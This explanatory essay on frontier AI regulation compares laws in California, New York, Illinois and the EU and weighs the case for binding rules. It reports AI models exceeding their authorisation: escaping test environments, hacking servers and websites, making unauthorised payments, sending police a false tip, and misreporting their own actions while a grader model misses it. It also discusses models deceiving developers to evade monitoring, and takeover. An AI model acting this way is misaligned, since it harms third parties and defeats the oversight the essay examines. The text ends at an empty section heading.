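# Can practical regulation of AI prevent catastrophe, and who should write it?

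## The two questions and the terms they turn on

Frontier AI regulation is the laws and official rules that governments apply to the most capable general-purpose AI models (frontier models) and the companies that train them (frontier developers). In 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI safety, and Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety. The European Union enacted its AI Act the following year. President Donald Trump's second administration then set out to remove AI rules, but several American states passed their own. The administration's position shifted slightly in April 2026, when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, restricted access to Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. According to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of nine sets of AI rules by the Washington think tank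 CSIS, the White House briefly explored government review of the most capable models before release. In June the White House settled for a voluntary scheme for companies.

Debates about AI regulation usually involve two questions. The first is whether the rules that governments can pass and enforce would stop AI from causing a catastrophe. The second is who can be trusted to write those rules, since companies, officeholders and others with a stake may shape them to their own advantage.

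A law can do well on one of the two questions and badly on the other. If legislators with no ties to the industry require every developer to publish a safety plan, but the plans have no bearing on which models are released, the law is free of industry influence and prevents nothing. If the largest developers draft a licensing law that keeps dangerous models off the market, but compliance costs so much that no smaller rival can enter, the law works and its authors profit from it. Knowing who wrote a rule therefore doesn't establish whether it works. Authorship can still affect whether a law works, because an author who would rather escape regulation has a reason to write a useless one.

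The American state laws show how easily the two questions can be confused. CSIS found that the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law. In the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) report *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey defends that outcome, arguing that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican congressman, said in a post reported in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and fund the politicians who vote on them. His complaint is usually called regulatory capture, in which rules gradually come to serve the interests of those they regulate. Bailey and Massie could both be right about the same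 law, because Bailey's claim is about what works and Massie's is about who writes the rules.

### What counts as a catastrophe

In this dispute, a catastrophic outcome means harm on the scale of mass casualties, very large economic loss, or a lasting loss of human control over AI or government. Legislators needed a more exact definition, and those in the United States defined it numerically.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, came first. Its text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws. A "catastrophic risk" under the statute is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will contribute materially to harm above either of two thresholds. One is "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people". The alternative is damaged or lost property worth "more than one billion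 dollars". The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition counts serious injuries the same as deaths, so an accident that seriously hurts 51 people and kills nobody qualifies. Slow or scattered harm mostly does not. A thousand separate AI-run frauds of $2 million each add up to $2 billion, but they qualify only if a court treats them as one incident. The definition mainly determines which risks a developer has to assess and write about, and causing a catastrophe is not in itself a violation.

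New York and Illinois adopted California's definition nearly word for word. New York first had a different definition but replaced it with California's in the amended law, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) recounts. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adds that a fall in the value of shares does not count as lost property, which matters because bad news can cut a technology company's market value by billions. The figure of 50 has no scientific basis. An analysis for the California State Assembly shows that an earlier draft of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 people, and SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have set the threshold for property losses at $500 million.

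The EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk" without a numerical threshold. In the European Commission's *Article 3*, the Act's list of definitions, a systemic risk is one that arises from the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The term determines what a developer must assess in advance. The Act's rules on reporting harm afterwards use a separate term, "serious incident", which starts at the death of, or serious harm to, one person. California's catastrophic risk, with its threshold of 50 people, is therefore better compared with Europe's systemic risk, which is both broader and vaguer.

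Neither definition matches what people fear most. The American one puts fifty-one serious injuries, the toll of a bad factory accident, in the same legal category as an engineered pandemic that kills millions. A law could have a good record against "catastrophic risk" as the statutes define it and still do nothing about the worst cases.

### Misuse, loss of control and seizure of power

Misuse is the most familiar route to catastrophe. Someone who wants to cause mass harm uses a model to get the expertise or labour they lack, such as the steps for making a pathogen or a working attack on a power grid. Mythos worried officials because a model that finds vulnerabilities for defenders can also find them for attackers. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, make misuse harder to prevent because users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot recall the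 copies.

Loss of control means that an AI system pursues something its developer and users did not intend, and they cannot correct it or shut it down. This can happen without anyone acting maliciously. SB 53 requires developers to report one early warning sign, which is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside any test meant to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Newsweek describes chief executives and whistleblowers warning about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. Much of that research would take place inside a company, on models that nobody outside has seen.

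In a seizure of power, a head of government, a general or the leadership of a company uses AI to take power illegitimately or to hold on to it. The AI systems do what their operators want, and the danger comes from the operators' aims. People who attempt this have always depended on soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom might refuse. AI systems able to do those people's work might remove the need for their consent. This is the most speculative of the routes to catastrophe, and the one that American state law leaves out.

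The opening findings of California's SB 53 refer to "malicious uses and malfunctions", such as hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. A bloodless takeover that destroyed no property would fall below both of the statute's thresholds. The definition also exempts risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". This exemption is defensible because a state is badly placed to police the armed forces, but it excludes the most powerful potential user of these systems as long as that user acts lawfully. The European definition is broader and refers to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. CSIS notes that the EU's code of practice for developers adds large-scale manipulation to the risks.

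Whether a rule works depends on which route to catastrophe it is meant to block. Testing a model before release can reveal whether it would help people with weapons, but the test comes too late if the model escapes its developer's control in the laboratory. Testing may be worse than useless against a seizure of power if the people seizing power run the testing agency.

### Binding regulation and its neighbours

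Binding regulation means rules that a public authority can enforce by penalty or order, whether or not the company agrees. New York's attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The European Commission (2026) says that it can demand information and access from developers of the most advanced models, require them to reduce a risk, and fine them up to 3% of global annual turnover. The strictest form of binding rule is pre-release approval, or licensing, under which a developer may not release a model until an authority agrees. OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023. Neither the EU nor any American state requires licensing today.

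A voluntary commitment is a company's promise about safety that no authority can enforce as such. The best-known recent example is the accord that six AI companies signed with Trump on September 29, 2026. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) but creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." AI companies made earlier safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and an outside tracker that CSIS cites gives Anthropic a B– for keeping them and the other leading developers a C or worse.

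Binding and voluntary rules are less distinct than these definitions suggest. New York's law lets the attorney general penalize a large developer for failing to follow its own safety framework, the published account of which dangers the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The company therefore decides most of what the state enforces. In Europe, by contrast, the Act sets the duties and a voluntary code of practice details how to meet them. If we know only that a rule is binding, we know who can enforce it but little about who decided what it requires.

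Technical standards are agreed specifications for how to build or test something. They have no legal force until a law or contract refers to them, but missing standards can delay a law. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses in part because the standards for them were not ready.

Liability works through the courts after harm has occurred. An injured person can sue, and the prospect of paying damages is supposed to make companies careful beforehand. New York's Act keeps liability separate from regulation by giving private citizens no right to sue over violations, while leaving existing remedies under other law unchanged. Government purchasing is an even weaker form of control. An agency can refuse to buy a model that lacks certain safeguards, but a developer that dislikes the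 terms can sell to somebody else.

### What "practical" means

A practical rule is one that a legislature could pass, an agency could staff and a court would uphold.

California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, and it would also have placed duties on operators of computing clusters. Industry fought the bill, and Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, a bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, without the shutdown provision. What can pass changes over time, though. Legislators added mandatory outside evaluation to SB 53 and then removed it, and New York's legislators did the same with the RAISE Act, but Illinois enacted independent audits in July 2026. Public opinion may make stricter laws possible. Newsweek cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI.

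Staffing gets less attention but may matter as much. Lawfare cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the planned staff and budget of the EU's AI Office inadequate for enforcement and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. New York charges large developers for the running costs of the office that oversees them.

In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Congress could displace those laws more simply through preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025 but dropped it.

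A worldwide halt to the development of advanced AI is a different kind of proposal because no single legislature can deliver it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said he would be open to a verifiable pause if it was "truly global" and included China, but that he thinks this is unlikely. The UN secretary-general called for a global system of AI governance in July 2026, during the summer covered by Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). A halt could still be the right policy, but the case for one rests on what rival governments would agree to and could verify. A pause in one country falls between practical regulation and a worldwide halt. Senator Bernie Sanders has called on Congress to enact one, but Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance expert, told Newsweek it was uncertain whether any legal mechanism for a federally mandated pause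 exists.

### The actors and the rules in force

Few companies are involved, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Nvidia is the main supplier of chips, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek compete from outside American jurisdiction. The White House has set the direction of federal policy so far. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, tests frontier models before release under agreements with five of the companies. In Congress, two Democrats and a Republican are launching a House caucus on AI safety. State attorneys general and a few state agencies, including California's Office of Emergency Services and New York's Department of Financial Services, administer the state laws, and the AI Office administers the EU's. Academics, advocacy groups, the donors who fund some of those groups, and private testers and auditors are also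 involved. Several proposals would turn such testers into independent verification organizations, which are private bodies that the government approves to examine developers.

The table gives the main rules as of December 2026, and all the binding ones come from a state or from Europe. The state dates come from three law firms' notes: Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). According to the National Law Review, a 2026 amendment to the EU's AI Act postponed the rules on high-risk uses but left those for general-purpose models on schedule. The federal review framework dates from a White House meeting described in Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

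| Rule | Jurisdiction | Binding? | Date of effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | International | No | May 2024 |
| AI Act, duties for the most advanced models | European Union | Yes | August 2, 2025; enforceable from August 2, 2026 |
| SB 53 | California | Yes | January 1, 2026 |
| Framework for government review of frontier models | United States (federal) | No | August 2026 |
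| White House accord | United States (federal) | No | September 29, 2026 |
| RAISE Act | New York | Yes | January 1, 2027 |
| SB 315 | Illinois | Yes | January 1, 2027; audits from January 1, 2028 |

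## The argument for binding rules soon, premise by premise

On September 16, 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) and 19 other organizations wrote to US Senate leaders asking for binding AI rules. They wanted the government, rather than AI companies, to set enforceable safety standards for advanced models. They also asked for mandatory independent audits and a federal law that sets minimum requirements and lets states go further. Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies signed, so support for such rules reaches well beyond groups that specialize in AI.

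Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, had made much of the same case three years earlier. The 24 authors, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, thought industry self-regulation was an important first step but probably wouldn't be enough. The argument has five premises:

1. Frontier models may soon be able to cause a catastrophe, or help someone cause one.
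2. The developer would bear only a small part of the loss.
3. Competition punishes a developer that slows down alone.
4. Voluntary commitments do not hold under that pressure.
5. Waiting to regulate costs more than acting early.

If all five premises are true, governments should impose binding rules soon. Someone who rejects one of them might still want regulation, but of a different kind or at a later date.

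### How close the danger is

The best evidence that models are becoming dangerous comes from hacking. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI rated its Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level on its own risk scale and one that none of its earlier models had reached. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI has commercial reasons to call its product powerful, but it had already disclosed in July that one of its systems had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. The system used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to Ortutay's *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026).

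In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues thought no model yet posed severe risks to public safety. They still wanted regulation to start early, because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed in testing, and users find ways around a released model's safeguards. Capabilities also spread quickly. Within a week of Meta announcing its LLaMA model that year, users had posted it on several websites against Meta's terms.

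Some insiders fear far worse than hacking. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend), put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026). *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) calls extinction the expected outcome of building superintelligence with anything like today's methods. Nobody can check such estimates against past cases, but the argument for regulation doesn't depend on them. Franzen isn't very worried about extinction but is worried about people using AI to oppress, hurt and kill others, which would satisfy the premise if it happened on a large enough scale.

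Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, disagree about the speed. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the slow pace at which people and organizations change will determine the speed of its effects more than capability will. They also see a growing gap between tasks whose success is easy to verify, where AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended tasks. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. That result counts against forecasts in which AI systems soon build much better AI systems. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, argues more narrowly that today's agents are too unreliable for a takeover, but expects the gap between capability and reliability to close.

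These objections work better against loss of control than against misuse. Models improve fastest at tasks like hacking, where success is easy to verify. Attackers can also tolerate an unreliable model, because a failed attempt sets them back little and one success may be enough. Slow institutions don't hold attackers back much either. A hospital may take years to adopt an AI system, but an attacker can use one against it without its approval.

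So the premise holds best for large cyberattacks. The evidence is thinner for biological weapons. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) mentions a synthetic virus that Stanford researchers created with AI, but we can't infer much from trained researchers' work about what a novice could do with AI. The evidence for a takeover by AI systems is still mostly forecasts.

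### Who pays if it goes wrong

Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected loss is $10 billion. If the developer is worth $1 trillion, it can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion. Suppose also that a safeguard costs $3 billion and removes the risk entirely. Paying for it would leave society $7 billion better off but the developer $2 billion worse off, so a developer that cared only about money would skip it.

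Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. The threat of damages doesn't deter a defendant from risking losses it could never pay for. The cap comes from limited liability, which means shareholders can lose their investment but not their other assets.

The problem appears only when the harm exceeds what the developer is worth. The property damage threshold in California's SB 53 is $1 billion, and a trillion-dollar company could pay for a disaster of that size a thousand times over. For such harm, people who think existing law is enough have a reasonable case. Negligence law already applies to AI companies, requires no new agency, and doesn't depend on courts predicting which dangers will turn up. Regulators also already oversee aircraft, medicines and banks, where companies might use AI.

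Even then, victims have to prove which model harmed them and that its developer was careless. It's also unclear who has committed a crime when a model breaks into a computer against its developer's wishes, because American computer-crime law mostly punishes people who break in intentionally. Anderljung and colleagues add that rules for particular industries miss many of the dangerous users, since criminals and hostile governments are harder to regulate than a power company. Legislators could close part of the gap by making developers insure themselves against disasters, but that would also be a binding rule.

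A less obvious objection is that developers don't collect most of the benefits of AI either. If a model speeds up medical research, patients may gain far more than the company earns. A developer that considers only its own profits and losses could therefore be too cautious as well as too reckless. This is a good reason not to delay useful models on slight evidence, but it hardly justifies skipping safeguards that leave the benefits intact, such as better isolation of test environments.

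### Slowing down alone

Competition adds to the problem. In a simple example, two firms, A and B, are about to release rival models, and each can either slow down and make its model safe or race ahead. If they move at the same pace, each earns $10 billion. If only one races, it earns $14 billion and the other earns $6 billion. Racing carries the risk from the earlier example, so a firm that races bears an expected loss of $1 billion and imposes another $9 billion on everyone else. The table gives the results in billions of dollars, after subtracting each firm's own expected loss.

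| | B slows down | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A slows down** | A gets 10, B gets 10; others lose 0 | A gets 6, B gets 13; others lose 9 |
| **A races** | A gets 13, B gets 6; others lose 9 | A gets 9, B gets 9; others lose 18 |

A is $3 billion better off racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get $9 billion each, even though they would get $10 billion each if both slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

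In this example, a firm's best choice also depends on who pays for the loss. If a racing firm bore the whole $10 billion expected loss, it would get $4 billion against a slow rival and nothing against a racing one. Slowing down would then be the better choice whatever its rival did, and neither firm would need an order to do it. A penalty could have the same effect if it cost a racing firm more than $3 billion on average. New York's maximum of $3 million for a repeat violation is a thousandth of that. The EU's maximum of 3% of annual turnover exceeds $3 billion only for a company with turnover above $100 billion.

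OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows the disadvantages of slowing down. In August it paused some of its work on new models because of safety concerns. Days earlier, Anthropic had said that it trusted its existing safeguards and so saw no need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The extra safety monitoring raised OpenAI's computing overhead during development by 20%, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. When OpenAI held back a finished model in September, some users promised to switch to Anthropic, according to Jackson's *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026).

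But OpenAI did slow down, contrary to the table. Real companies face each other repeatedly, and a firm may hold back now if it expects its rivals to do the same later. Customers may also pay more for a model they trust. The table also leaves out the benefits of competition. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argue that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

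Restraint of this kind lasts only if each company can see what the others are doing, and most training happens in private. A company that expects a decisive lead also has less reason to worry about what its rivals do later. OpenAI itself doesn't think the companies can sustain this restraint alone. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action among developers, combined with government measures that change their incentives and make monitoring easier.

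A third firm in another country poses a harder problem. An American law could change the payoffs for A and B while a Chinese developer kept racing. How much this weakens the case for binding rules depends on how far behind that developer is and whether it can copy what the leaders release.

### What happened to the companies' promises

In 2023 a group of AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored what the companies had publicly done to meet them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, the members of an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, each scored at least 60%, so the companies nearest the frontier could show that they had done most of what they promised. However, the promises were often vaguely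 worded, and the White House had set up no way to check whether companies kept them.

Anthropic made the clearest retreat. Its 2023 safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed it to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safety measures. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Firstpost reports that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, which are very close to the reasons one would expect if the argument for binding rules is right. Anthropic (2026) said that the revision would make its decisions more transparent and accountable, and the July version provides for published risk reports and outside reviewers. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi concluded that Anthropic had basically given up on hard commitments, but gave it credit for admitting this instead of quietly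 breaking its word later.

OpenAI's record that year was better. Its *Preparedness Framework* commits the company to hold back models with dangerous capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and to add safeguards during development for models at the Critical level. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted one of them on August 28 under new security requirements. In late September it paused the training of its most advanced models again.

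Then, on September 28, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within what users had authorized and the other on reporting the actions it had taken (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

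This is the best single piece of evidence that voluntary restraint can work. No American law required OpenAI to hold the model back, and the announcement came a day before its developer conference. Jackson points out that investors had been reacting badly to talk about safety, which counts against the suspicion that the announcement was a publicity stunt.

Still, OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result. Jackson gives the company credit for the decision but thinks no private company should make it. OpenAI was also already selling GPT-6 Astra. In simulations run by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, that model had carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. In August, *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, by the campaigners Bilge and Miotti (2026), had cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled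 the team that judged whether its models crossed the danger thresholds.

The incidents of 2026 show how well developers notice and report dangerous behaviour when they mostly decide for themselves what to report. The table lists five of them.

| Developer | What the model did | When | Made public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | Hacked three companies during a cybersecurity test | May | September 18, after a newspaper's inquiry |
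| OpenAI | Bypassed access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data | June | October |
| OpenAI | Made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that testers had not given it | June 26 | October |
| OpenAI | Broke into Hugging Face's servers | By mid-July | July |
| Anthropic | Sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about an unsolved homicide | July 18 | October 9 |

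By October 16 OpenAI had published 19 cases. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, found that most dated from May or June and that OpenAI had not discovered or disclosed them until months later. Australia's prime minister complained that the company took too long to reveal a breach of a Medicare statistics portal. Anthropic found three break-ins by its own models only after reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. In the hospital data case, the question of whether the model's actions were ethical came up repeatedly in its written reasoning, but the model went ahead. A second model, which OpenAI used to grade the work, did not consistently flag the behaviour.

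Industry critics said many of these events were ordinary security lapses. The same contractor, Irregular, ran the tests in which Google's and Meta's models got out. None of the known incidents came close to a catastrophe. But if careless security explains them, the case for rules gets stronger, because a security requirement is much easier to write than a requirement that a model behave well.

The companies also deserve some credit. Much of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the companies' own searches and reports, and in November OpenAI agreed to let four outside organizations assess its models and safeguards. A badly designed law could discourage such openness, because companies could avoid having to report incidents by not looking for them.

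Some companies kept their voluntary commitments even when doing so hurt them. But the record suggests that a commitment lasts only as long as the company wants to keep it, and that outsiders may find out late when something goes wrong. That is enough to support the argument for binding rules, because a catastrophe requires only one careless developer, and scores for the 2023 commitments ranged from 13% to 83%.

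### Acting early or waiting

Laws are slow. The EU could not enforce its AI Act's duties on the most advanced models until about two years after enacting the law, and Illinois left about a year and a half between enacting its audit requirement and starting the audits. California's SB 53 took effect only about three months after it was enacted, though an earlier bill had failed. Models change much faster. In June 2026 OpenAI was testing models in its GPT-5.6 Sol family. By the end of September it had released their successor, GPT-6 Astra, and shelved the version after that.

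If the risk in the earlier example recurs every year, each year without a rule that would remove it has an expected cost of $10 billion. Waiting a year makes sense only if the later rule would be better by more than that.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society can change its course easily but doesn't know what its effects will be. Later the effects are clear, but people have built their work and businesses around the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive. Changing course late may be even harder with AI, because nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

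Those who want to wait fear that early rules will lock in mistakes. Anderljung and colleagues shared this worry, warning that premature rules could ossify and that heavy burdens could hold back safety research. A possible example is the threshold of 10^26 operations used in training, which they mentioned as a way regulators might initially identify frontier models and which SB 53 also uses. They noted that better data and algorithms can produce an equally capable model with less computation. As training methods improve, dangerous models may fall below the threshold, and companies that have planned around it will have a reason to oppose changing it.

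Kapoor and colleagues would put more of the effort into making society better at withstanding misuse and accidents, because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available whatever happens at the frontier. They call this resilience and consider it the most neglected defence against AI risks. They accept that slowing the pace of change can gain valuable time, but object to treating slower AI progress as the main way to keep people safe.

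This is a strong argument that rules for a few developers won't be enough, but a weak one against having such rules. Resilience may also need binding rules. For example, Anderljung and colleagues want companies that make DNA to order to screen requests for dangerous sequences. If screening were voluntary, someone trying to make a pathogen could order from a company that doesn't screen.

Collingridge himself recommended decisions that are easy to correct. A duty to report incidents is a good early rule by that test. It costs little, a legislature can repeal it, and it produces the information that later rules will need. Licensing is harder to undo, because the agency that grants the licences and the companies that hold them will both defend it. Anderljung and colleagues similarly wanted governments to start on standards and information-gathering at once, and to reserve licensing for the riskiest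 activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate.

### The premises that carry the weight

The argument depends mostly on the claims that the danger is near and that waiting does more harm than acting early. The claim that developers would bear little of the loss is almost certainly true once the harm exceeds what a company is worth, because the company can't pay more than that. Much of the harm from racing follows from this. Promises by the better companies can't settle whether binding rules are needed, as long as a worse company can ignore its own promises.

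Estimates of the danger, by contrast, change the answer directly. At a 0.1% chance of $10 trillion in harm, a rule that removes the risk is worth up to $10 billion. To a sceptic who puts the chance at 0.001%, the same rule is worth at most $100 million, which might cover incident reports and some outside testing but wouldn't justify holding back a valuable model for months. The evidence from 2026 is good enough to support cheap rules that a legislature can reverse, even for someone who shares Kapoor and colleagues' doubts about the speed of change. Justifying licensing requires a higher estimate of the danger, and the evidence for one currently comes mainly from what models have done in cybersecurity.

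## What a rule must do to prevent a catastrophe

A cheap, reversible rule is still a waste if it prevents nothing. At least five things have to go right between a rule and an averted catastrophe:

1. The rule covers the model and what the company is doing with it.
2. Someone detects the danger.
3. Someone judges correctly how serious it is.
4. Someone has the authority to act.
5. The action comes in time.

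Suppose each of the five steps works 80% of the time, given that the earlier ones worked. The chance that all five work is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%, so a rule made of fairly reliable parts would fail about two times in three. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured how reliable any of the steps is, but with any figures a rule can be no more reliable than its least reliable step. If the chance of detection were 10% and the other steps stayed at 80%, the rule would work about 4% of the time. Perfecting the other four steps would raise that only to 10%.

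A second safeguard helps a lot if it's independent of the first. If two independent rules each have a 33% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 55%. Backing up every step within a rule helps more. If each step has two independent safeguards that each work 80% of the time, the step is 96% reliable, and five such steps all work 82% of the time. In practice, safeguards often share a weak point. If every rule relies on the developer's own tests, and those tests catch 80% of dangers, adding more rules can't raise the share caught above 80%.

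### Which steps each instrument strengthens

The table compares six instruments with the laws of California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act), Illinois (SB 315) and the European Union (the AI Act).

| Instrument | Steps it strengthens most | Use in the four laws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published safety framework | Detection | All three state laws, and the EU's voluntary code |
| Incident reporting | Detection, mainly of the next danger | All four |
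| Independent audit | Judgement | Illinois, from 2028 |
| Pre-release approval | Authority and timing | None |
| Liability | No single step, but it gives developers a reason to improve all of them | Mostly left to existing law |
| Limit on the pace of development | Timing | None |

None of these instruments does anything for coverage, which depends on how a law defines the models and companies it applies to.

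SB 53, whose text AGORA reproduces, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model's capabilities are dangerous and what it does when they are. It must also cover how the company uses outside assessors, protects unreleased models from theft, and handles risks from models it uses internally. With each new release, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. New York and Illinois take the same approach.

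These duties help with detection, because it's hard to publish test results without running tests. They do much less for judgement and authority. The company decides how much danger is acceptable, and SB 53 gives the state no power to block a model's release. The attorney general can only sue afterwards, for up to $1 million per violation.

The EU's AI Act depends less on what companies promise. It requires developers of the most advanced models to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, to assess and reduce systemic risks, and to protect the models against theft. The European Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, a much stronger power than California has. But the Commission has had its enforcement powers only since August 2, 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

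Incident reporting gives the government information that the developer already has. California allows 15 days from the discovery of a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours. SB 53 recognizes four kinds of incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's parameters without permission, and a person dies or suffers an injury;
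- a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers an injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can lead to a report before the harm has happened.

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 was a good test of this list, which did badly. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber intelligence agency, noted that one of the models involved was an unreleased internal prototype. Nobody was hurt, and California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, the law's author, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed the stricter SB 1047 instead.

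This is an awkward result for a law meant mainly to gather evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a response to the dilemma of acting too early or too late. The law therefore leaves companies to manage the risks and has the state check what they report, so that later rules can rest on better information. By that standard, SB 53 should have produced a report on the most informative incident of its first year, even if it doesn't need to stop a catastrophe itself. The public learned of the break-in only because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

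OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI would define these incidents as conduct that could get past another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This is a better trigger than injury because it depends on what the model did, whether or not anyone was hurt.

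Employees can also detect dangers that a company doesn't report. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer outside the safety team who notices something alarming gets none of the new protections. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traces this narrow definition to late amendments. The title's "illusion" is a little strong, since the law leaves California's general whistleblower protections in place for everyone else.

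Audits add a second opinion, but their value depends on what the auditor has to check. A company with a weak framework can pass if the auditor checks only whether it followed the framework. Annual audits are also slow when a company releases several models a year.

If a model needs approval before release, as a new drug does, it stays off the market while the regulator decides, so delay favors safety. But officials can judge only what the tests reveal, and the requirement doesn't apply to a model the company uses only internally.

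Liability gives developers a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has foreseen, but it is weakest for the worst cases, because no company could pay the damages. SB 53 gives victims no new right to sue, and *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators gave up liability provisions before passing it.

A limit on the pace of development, such as a compulsory gap between generations of models, would give testers, regulators and potential victims more time, but it wouldn't find any dangers by itself. It would also need a measure of how fast models are improving, and computing power is becoming a worse measure of that.

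### California's first year

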